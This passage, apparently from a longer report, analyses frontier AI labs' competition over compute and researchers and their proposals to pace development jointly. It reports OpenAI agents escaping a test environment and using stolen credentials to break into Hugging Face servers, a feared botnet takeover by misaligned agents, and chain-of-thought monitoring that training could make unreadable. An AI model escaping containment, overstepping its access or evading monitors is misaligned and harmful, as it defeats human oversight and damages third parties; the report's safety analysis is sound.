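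A training run of 10^26 operations is small compared with a frontier lab's total compute. An H100 running at a quarter of its rated 16-bit speed would take about 112 million hours to complete it, which would cost roughly $220 million at $2 an hour. All the chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could have completed it in about four days.

Labs need so much more than this partly because they serve customers, and partly because they use most of their research compute for work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that such runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The shares were 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two Chinese companies. The companies spent the rest on experiments, artificial training data and models they never released.

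Those experiments are how labs find better algorithms, so algorithmic progress itself depends on compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

Under the assumed exponents, doubling compute alone speeds up progress by 37 per cent, and halving it slows progress by 27 per cent. More compute speeds up progress for a wide range of exponents, because researchers without chips cannot find out which of their ideas work. Some ideas also show their full benefit only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. A lab with few chips might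 test and wrongly discard it. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

The ranking of the labs also suggests that compute matters but does not alone determine which labs lead. Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025 but overtook it in revenue the following year. Meta had nearly as much as Anthropic, by the median estimates, and was still trying to catch up. A lab needs enough chips to test its ideas and serve its customers, but beyond that, the quality of its research can outweigh a rival's larger supply.

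Kaplan's figures weaken the case for limiting the size of single training runs, since a lab could advance the frontier without reaching a high limit. A limit on all capability research would also restrict the experiments. By Tadepalli's formula, cutting research's share of compute from 66 to 20 per cent, as in Dean and Larsen's example, would slow software progress by about 42 per cent if labour stayed the same. But if the lab's total compute quadrupled every year, research would have as much compute as it had before the cut after about ten months, so a limit on the share would have to tighten over time to keep research slow.

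Smaller training runs also make it easier to cheat on an agreement or catch up in secret. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, calls the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips. At the utilisation assumed above, about 52,000 H100s could complete 10^26 operations in three months, using roughly 75 megawatts, about a quarter of the power of Colossus 1. One reply pointed out that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so the strongest may have used more compute. A secret project would also need the algorithms that made such a small run sufficient, and finding them independently could take far more compute than the run itself. It could save much of that compute by learning what worked from a leading lab's publications, models or former employees.

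## How labs compete for researchers

A lab can learn much of what a rival knows by hiring its researchers, and since 2025 labs have offered a few researchers more than most chief executives earn. This competition could make coordination on safety harder, because it gives staff a stake in fast growth and can narrow the gaps between labs. But it could also help coordination, because it gives researchers power over their employers and spreads people who know each other across rival companies.

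### What is known about pay

In June 2025 Meta was recruiting for a new lab devoted to superintelligence, or AI that exceeds human abilities. Sam Altman claimed on a podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of his best people had accepted (Quartz, *Sam Altman says Meta is dangling $100 million signing bonuses*). Less than two weeks later, Meta had hired four OpenAI researchers (Sternlicht, 2025, *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for ‘superintelligence’ effort*).

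Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, disputed the terms and told staff that Altman was "being dishonest", according to Entrepreneur's *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*. He said that $100 million was the total value of some packages, not a signing bonus, and that only a small number of leadership roles commanded a premium, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. His version is plausible, since *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers* reports that most of Meta's named officers have earned between $20 million and $24 million a year, which comes to $80 million to $96 million over four years.

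Fortune (2025) reported Meta pay packages of up to $300 million over four years, and a $200 million deal for Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on AI models. Neither figure comes from Meta, and both cover only a handful of people, so they are weak evidence of what a typical researcher earns.

The largest reported pay package would cost $75 million a year, while Anthropic spent over $100 million a day on compute in the third quarter of 2026. A researcher who found a way to save 1 per cent of that compute would save the company about $400 million a year. This helps explain why labs that can afford the chips also bid so much for the few people who might use them better.

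According to OODA Loop, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers because it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, and said his employees were staying anyway.

### Who is moving where

Several well-known researchers changed labs in the summer of 2026. Noam Shazeer, who co-led the development of Google's Gemini models, announced on 18 June that he was joining OpenAI. Google had paid about $2.7 billion to bring him back from his own start-up less than two years earlier, according to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026). The next day, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, announced a move to Anthropic. Luke Metz, who had left OpenAI for a start-up in 2024 and returned in early 2026, had joined Meta by August. Fried confirmed that move with a source familiar with the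 matter in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (2026).

Two companies have tried to measure the wider flow of researchers. Zeki Data, a British firm, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Nolan (2026) published its results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many people were still at a lab two years after joining it.

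| Lab | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) | Still there after two years (SignalFire) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 in 2025 | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 27% | 78% |
| Meta | 3 in 2025 | – | 64% (whole company) |

DeepMind's ratio had been about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. The drop does not necessarily mean that its staff became more eager to leave, because the ratio also depends on how fast a lab grows. If two labs each lose a tenth of their staff in a year, one that doubles in size makes 11 hires for every departure, while one that grows by a tenth makes only 2. The ratio also varies with the definitions used. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were adding engineers only two to three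 times as fast as they were losing them.

SignalFire also found that engineers were 8 times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1. The labs' different sizes could explain part of this. If one lab has five times as many engineers as another and each loses the same fraction to the other, five engineers leave the larger lab for every one who leaves the smaller. SignalFire acknowledged that DeepMind's larger and longer-serving team made some of the imbalance predictable. These ratios are from May 2025. SignalFire (2026) did not update them, but it found that human resources and recruiting made up 9.2 per cent of the staff at six AI labs, a higher share than at the big technology companies.

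### Shares that reward growth

Labs pay researchers partly in shares, which usually vest (become the employee's own) over several years. Suppose a researcher receives shares worth $4 million, and a quarter of them vest at the end of each year. If the share price stays flat, the researcher gets $4 million. If it doubles every year, the four instalments are worth $2 million, $4 million, $8 million and $16 million, for a total of $30 million. A lab that paused and stopped growing would have to make up the $26 million difference or risk losing the researcher to a lab that was still growing.

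Some evidence suggests that researchers respond to this. Current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before their stock-market listings was one reason for the recent departures. According to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), Amodei has warned his staff that more and more people were joining for the money and not the mission.

Employees' financial interests could also affect how a lab is run. At Anthropic, a trust meant to keep the company to its mission can choose most of the directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic plans to issue its employees a special class of shares with votes on a few matters. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. People whose wealth depends on the share price could therefore help override it.

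But shares tie staff to their employer less firmly than the example suggests. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Meta compensated recruits for the shares they gave up by leaving a rival. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* points out that a stock-market listing would also let employees sell their shares, and a researcher who is already rich can afford to resign or displease management. Many employees who presumably held shares signed the 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" statement. Shares give staff the most reason to resist a pause if only their own lab would pause. If all the labs paused, the shares might still lose value, but no rival could offer faster growth.

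### Departures and the size of a lead

Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI, according to Zeki. They may not take documents or trade secrets with them, but they know which approaches failed, and that alone could save a competitor months of experiments.

DeepMind has tried to stop rivals from learning from its published work. It introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers about generative AI, Nolan reported, citing the Financial Times. An embargo doesn't stop a rival from hiring a paper's author, and it may encourage the author to leave. Zeki's researchers think the tighter rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who want to publish.

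Such moves are easy in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, because the state has refused since 1872 to enforce most non-compete clauses, which bar departing employees from working for a competitor for a set period. Since 2024 it has also forbidden employers to try to enforce clauses signed in other states. English courts uphold a non-compete clause if its scope is reasonable. Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind had used clauses of up to a year for some British staff, who stayed on its payroll during that time. A year's absence is a serious obstacle when the followers are only months behind the leaders. Chinese law allows clauses of up to two years if the employer pays compensation. Fortune (2025) reported in June that AI companies were trying to keep elite researchers with strict non-competes and high pay.

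Hiring researchers from the leading lab can narrow its lead, but the reward for leading remains. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this combination makes the leader less careful. Hiring is unlikely to calm the race as immediate publication does in Gan's model, because it spreads knowledge slowly and only to labs that can pay.

Nobody has measured how much a lab's lead shrinks when a researcher leaves, and hiring top researchers does not guarantee a lead. Meta recruited more aggressively than any other lab in 2025 and was still trying to catch up a year later. Much of what a researcher can do depends on colleagues, software and chips that stay at the old lab.

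Researchers moving between labs could even help enforce a safety agreement. If 50 people knew that their lab was secretly breaking a promise to slow down, and a tenth of people in that position moved to rival labs each year, the first would leave after about ten weeks on average. Confidentiality agreements might keep that person quiet, but a lab considering cheating could not count on it.

### Whether researchers reward careful labs

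Some evidence supports Askell and colleagues' suggestion that careless labs could lose staff to careful ones. Jan Leike joined Anthropic in 2024 after complaining about OpenAI, and the broader movement of researchers between the two labs also fits. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an OpenAI investor says chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

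Researchers may also have moved to Anthropic for reasons other than safety. SignalFire attributed Anthropic's success to its intellectual culture, the autonomy and flexible working it offers, and Claude's popularity among developers, and did not mention safety. Anthropic was also growing faster than its rivals, which made its shares attractive. Meta has no particular reputation for caution, yet it hired more people from DeepMind than OpenAI did. To separate these motives, someone would have to ask a representative sample of researchers why they moved, or compare departures before and after a lab weakened its safety policy.

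Departures can also reduce safety. When cautious researchers leave a less careful lab, it loses its internal critics and may become even less careful. If they all join the same lab, that lab may become safer while its rivals keep racing. In most of the race models, the least careful competitor determines how fast the others move, so sorting researchers by their views could make agreement between the labs harder.

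### Staff pressure in autumn 2026

Researchers who stay can also influence a lab. Curi described a small group of elite researchers who challenged executives and shaped policy at OpenAI and other labs. They had this power because a lab cannot easily replace the few people who can improve its best models.

The clearest results were at OpenAI. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. At Anthropic, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues still at the company endorsed the criticism.

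It is hard to tell how much of this the researchers caused. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed the company's policy positions mainly to how fast its technology was advancing. Executives were also responding to safety incidents and a political backlash, and many had come to see some regulation as inevitable. The political donation is the best evidence of staff influence because Brockman abandoned a specific plan after criticism of it, but the timing does not prove that the criticism was the reason.

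Curi argues that any deal the labs strike with each other or with a government will have to satisfy their top scientists. This would help the labs agree to slow down if the scientists wanted that, but the scientists could also block an agreement they thought too weak. Their influence also makes a lab a less predictable partner. Officials in Washington complained to Curi that AI companies sometimes opposed regulation and sometimes supported it, and researchers complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

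### How many people work on safety

No public count of safety staff uses the same definition across all the frontier labs. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A large airliner seats 300 to 400 people, less than 2 per cent of the 20,900 researchers and engineers in Zeki's data. The two figures cover different companies and jobs, so the comparison shows only that safety specialists are probably a small minority.

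Counts within a single lab depend just as much on definitions. In 2024 a former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune that the number of people there working on the long-term safety of highly capable AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. A count that included everyone who tests products for misuse or trains models to refuse dangerous requests would have been much higher. Because there are so few safety specialists, they alone cannot put much pressure on a lab by threatening to leave. The threat is more effective when it comes from researchers who build the models.

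For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the item concerned safety, and counted it as safety research if that probability rounded up to one. Safety's share of publications fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and perhaps rose slightly at DeepMind. By the end of 2025, the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic was small enough that Finke thought a newcomer might rank them equally.

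The data are not good enough to rank the labs, as Finke largely accepts. The margins of error overlap or nearly do. The count understated Anthropic's safety work because it missed posts that the company publishes only on a separate alignment site. DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science, which lowers safety's share of its publications but not the amount of safety work it does. Labs also keep secret most of their research on making models more capable, so safety's share of what they publish may be far higher than its share of what they do. Anthropic's figure for safety's share of its research compute is a more direct measure, but it covers only one lab.

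### People who connect the labs

Researchers who have worked at several labs, or with outside evaluators, may carry ideas about safe practice from one organisation to another. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had such experience. Tomek Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Jasmine Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

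Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that before they joined OpenAI they started a position paper with people from across the industry. The paper was about chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, to catch bad intentions. A lab could lose this ability if it trained its models in ways that made the reasoning unreadable. Balesni later worked across companies on commitments to preserve it. Personal contacts thus helped rivals coordinate on safety by working on a common standard.

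But contacts can spread habits of racing as easily as habits of caution. Aggressive recruitment also creates bad feeling between companies, as the argument between Altman and Bosworth shows. And researchers can discuss a shared problem in detail only if their employers let them.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a serious accident in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

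News of the dismissals broke on 1 October. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company denied the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

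The researchers gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said the company objected, only verbally, to how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Wang said the stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

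In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the fired employees denied leaking to the press concerns about monitoring the company's Astra model. They also warned that the dismissals might become an excuse to end METR's work or restrict outside auditors, and that colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI denied that it had abandoned its safety commitments, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

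The public evidence does not show who is right. Employees can break information rules while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a genuine rule selectively. Competition makes such disputes more likely in either case, because information an evaluator needs about a model may also be valuable to a rival. If researchers cannot tell which conversations could get them fired, they will probably share less with outsiders, and the labs will find it harder to build the trust they need to coordinate.

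### When rivals agreed not to recruit from each other

Technology companies have coordinated on recruitment before, to save money. In the 2000s Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe, Intuit and Pixar agreed, mostly in pairs, not to approach each other's employees with job offers. Google, for example, had agreements with Apple, Intel and Intuit.

The companies kept these promises without a court to enforce them. Recruiting was easy to detect because an employee who was contacted might tell a manager, and the chief executives could complain to each other directly. When Steve Jobs complained in 2007 that a Google recruiter had contacted an Apple engineer, Google dismissed the recruiter. Jobs had also threatened Google with "war" if it hired from one of Apple's teams. Fast detection and a credible threat of retaliation also sustain restraint in the models of repeated races.

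The agreements were easier to keep than a limit on AI development would be, because both sides gained immediately. Each company gave up some chances to hire but kept its own staff for less money, at the employees' expense. Companies that refused to join still caused problems. Palm, a maker of handheld devices, rejected a similar proposal from Jobs as probably illegal, and Facebook declined Google's request to limit its recruiting and kept hiring Google's engineers.

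The US Justice Department sued the six companies in September 2010, arguing that the agreements reduced competition for skilled workers. They settled without paying a fine and accepted a five-year ban on such agreements. About 64,000 employees then brought a class action. Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm settled for $20 million. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe settled for $415 million in 2015, after a judge rejected an earlier $324.5 million offer as too low. The two settlements came to about $6,800 per employee before legal fees. The Justice Department announced in 2016 that it would treat new agreements of this kind as possible crimes, so the labs cannot lawfully end their bidding war by promising not to hire each other's researchers.

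## What lab leaders and staff say about slowing down together

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that and that it would be better for the world, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement", according to Fudenberg and Koh.

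If both men meant it, they would rather see every lab slow down than every lab race. That preference fits both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma, because even in a prisoner's dilemma a lab would advocate a pause that bound everyone. Amodei's remark about enforcement suggests that he expects some labs to cheat, or at least to suspect each other of cheating.

### The employees' statement

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that once AI automates AI research, its capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace this work. They turned to a government because each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The statement later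 reached 1,324 signatures, according to Willison.

The signatories asked only for the means to slow down if it became necessary. Someone who doubted it would ever be necessary could still sign, and signing committed no company to anything.

Both lab leaders and staff supported the statement. The first 20 names on its page include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, but nobody from SpaceX. Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the* that Anthropic endorsed it as a company. According to Axios, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

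The petition is a poor measure of staff opinion. The original 1,171 signatures equal about 6 per cent of the 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers whom Zeki Data tracked at ten companies, and some signatories have other jobs or work elsewhere. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, thought the request too weak or never seen it. Only a survey of a random sample of staff could distinguish these groups, and it could also measure how long a delay staff would accept.

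Some signatories gave their reasons in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. It matters in an assurance game, where a lab holds back only if it expects its rivals to do the same. Schulman also wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

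### Amodei's three steps and the replies

Two months later, Amodei called for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI's growing ability to build its successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

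Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believes that an extra year or two, if researchers used it to make AI act as people intend, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier lab gives embedded evaluators continuing access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
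2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that parts of this are legally difficult and need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step is the only one Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. It lets outsiders see what the company is doing but does not limit how fast it goes. The second and third steps do limit speed, but they depend on rivals and governments, so the plan is consistent with what Amodei said at Davos.

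Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards. Altman also warned against concentrating power over AI in a few hands and said that pacing did not mean ending innovation.

Hassabis had already published his own plan in July. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes it as a proposal for a standards body, funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, that would test models before release. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become binding. The body could delay a release, but a lab could still develop stronger models for its own use while it waited.

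Lab leaders agree most clearly on outside testing. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote in July that everyone at the frontier now accepted it, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Testing burdens a lab much less than a limit on its pace would, so this consensus is weak evidence that the leaders would accept such a limit.

### How to measure the pace

Amodei's call did not specify how to measure the pace of AI development, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) pointed out. If labs promise only to slow down, each can interpret the promise to suit itself, and none can prove that another has broken it. A shared measure would help whether labs need to punish violations or only to reassure each other.

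On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that labs should compare their models by perplexity (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text in documents it has not seen. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely continuations, so a lower number is better. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called loss.

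Under Pachocki's proposal, labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough. Altman and Greg Brockman developed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Altman and Brockman argued that rules have to be shared so that cautious labs do not fall behind. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not suggest a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules.

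Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed shared measures but objected that loss reflects only pretraining, in which a model learns by predicting text, and not reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for good results. He compared OpenAI's loss figures with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Faisal (2026) gives the numbers in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

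| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, although o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o. A rule banning models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

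Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a lab could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, and it would lose almost nothing by doing so. Labs that kept to the limit honestly would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

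A limit on loss would still slow progress somewhat. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that open-weight models with the same perplexity gain capability 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight models do overall, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. At that rate, labs under a limit would make about six months of progress in a year. Ivanov expects the slowdown to be no larger than this, since labs that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. He is unsure whether the estimate applies to closed models.

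Kaplan's objections apply most strongly to a limit based on loss alone, and Pachocki also wanted measurements besides loss. Kaplan would add the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded auditors would check these measurements for models that outsiders cannot use. The two scientists therefore disagree more about what to measure than about whether to have limits.

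Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet produced a number that labs could write into an agreement. Each measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of their loss curves are comparable. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that models split text differently, which changes the score. An outside evaluator could avoid some of these problems by testing every model on the same secret text and measuring the error per character.

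### Whether China or open models would take the lead

A common objection to slowing down is that it will hand the lead to China or to developers of open-weight models. Axios reported that American labs and policymakers both fear this. The objection applies mainly to a slowdown that excludes those competitors, so its strength depends on how far behind they are.

If the followers keep their pace, each month of delay by the leaders shortens their lead by a month, whether they stop completely or slow down gradually. Epoch AI found a lead of 6 to 7 months in cyber tasks. With that lead, the followers would catch up after a delay of 6 to 7 months, well short of the year or two that Amodei wants.

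The real margin is probably larger. Followers that learn from the leaders would slow down too, which is why the country six months behind in Gan's example needs 12 months to catch up. The leading labs also have models that the public comparison leaves out. For instance, the last system on Anthropic's loss curve is one that the company uses internally and has not released. On these figures, if China did not take part, American labs could delay by roughly six months to a year, and perhaps somewhat more, without falling behind. A longer delay would require a bigger lead or China's participation.

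Amodei argues that his plan for coordinated pacing would not sacrifice America's lead. In July he called for tighter controls on chips and on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). If these controls worked, they would give the labs more time. But the third step of his plan needs cooperation from the governments that the controls are meant to hold back, and those governments may see a joint slowdown as another attempt to keep them behind.

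Open-weight models pose a further problem because nobody can recall them once they are downloaded. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter in support of open models, according to Axios. He argued that such models give American developers and cyber defenders more tools. Senior staff from three of these companies signed the pacing statement released four days later. The two positions partly conflict, because an American lab that published a model near the frontier would help everyone outside an agreement to catch up. An agreement on pace would therefore have to cover the release of weights as well as training.

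### Whether the leaders mean it

Lab leaders who promise to pause if everyone else pauses have not had to give anything up so far, because the condition has never been met. A lab that intended to race would also have a reason to make this promise, since it gains if the promise persuades a rival to be careful. This is true even in the assurance game, where each lab prefers to be careful if its rival is, so rivals can infer little about a lab's plans from what it says.

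Critics also see commercial motives. Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would have the government require everyone to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. After the July statement, critics accused the signatories of virtue signalling and of seeking regulation that would favour their own companies, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). They also asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves.

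The timing adds to the suspicion. The Decoder reported that Anthropic filed a draft for its share offering in early June, some weeks before the employees' statement and three months before Amodei's essay. A company about to sell shares has reasons to look responsible to investors, customers and regulators. Karpf remarks that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. But investors in AI companies are paying for growth, and a call to slow down seems unlikely to attract them. Amodei had also said much the same at Davos, more than four months before the filing.

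Economic models explain why labs do not simply stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is high relative to the profit from going further, a firm that cares only about its own profits prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too. Such a firm would sincerely want a common rule but keep racing until it got one, like the labs in Gan's model.

A selfish firm would also prefer a rule that restricted its rivals more than itself, so the details of each proposal matter. Anthropic has already accepted embedded evaluators, so requiring them would be a smaller change for it than for a lab that has not. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 because nearly all its progress came after pretraining. A limit on loss would not have restricted most of that progress. Since GPT-5.3, however, OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly, so a limit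 adopted now could restrict OpenAI as well.

Actions that put a lab at a disadvantage are better evidence of its sincerity than statements. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Twelve days later Kaplan published Anthropic's curve, writing that he was "responding in kind". Anthropic had also just delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The disclosures hurt the two labs far less than a long slowdown would, but each gave a rival information that labs normally keep secret, and no contract or regulator required it.

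## Whether individual labs have kept their safety commitments

Frontier labs have promised in writing what they will do if a model becomes dangerous or a rival gets ahead. These promises are better evidence of the effect of competition than general support for a slowdown, because each is written down and dated. Labs have seldom broken a promise openly, and have more often rewritten it before it became hard to keep. OpenAI's Superalignment pledge comes closest to a clear breach, because the team reportedly never received its promised share of compute.

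### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made the most far-reaching promise. In its 2018 charter, it committed to stop competing with and start helping a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

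In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lab that meant this would feel no enmity towards a careful rival. If all labs felt the same way, the leader could be completely safe, because nobody would cut safety to overtake it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, among the arrangements meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

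*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, omits the OpenAI charter's clause about stepping aside. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the clause was still in the charter on OpenAI's website in June 2026. Altman also expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That is a weaker promise than the clause, since OpenAI would cooperate with its rivals while still competing with them.

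It would be hard to prove that OpenAI had broken the charter clause, because OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to building AGI to qualify. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, but OpenAI has given no public sign that it thinks Anthropic qualifies.

The change in emphasis could have reasons other than competition. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the company removed the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured as a for-profit business. Investors are unlikely to welcome a promise to hand the company's work to a competitor. However, OpenAI needed investors partly to pay for compute, so competition may have contributed indirectly.

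### Permission to respond to careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger levels, High and Critical, for a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its own requirements in one of these areas if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

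Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Its conditions prevent OpenAI from making its safeguards weaker than those of the least careful lab, but that lab's safeguards still determine how far OpenAI can lower its own. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards that rate 2. OpenAI could go down to 3 if it judged that the overall risk would barely change, and so could any other lab with the same clause.

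Whether that judgement is reasonable depends on the danger. A terrorist who can already get help from the rival's model gains little from a second source. But each poorly guarded model adds its own risk of an accident in which it escapes its developer's control. The condition about overall risk should therefore rule out most reductions in safeguards against such accidents, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met.

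Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and warned that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This clause is broader than OpenAI's and lists no comparable conditions.

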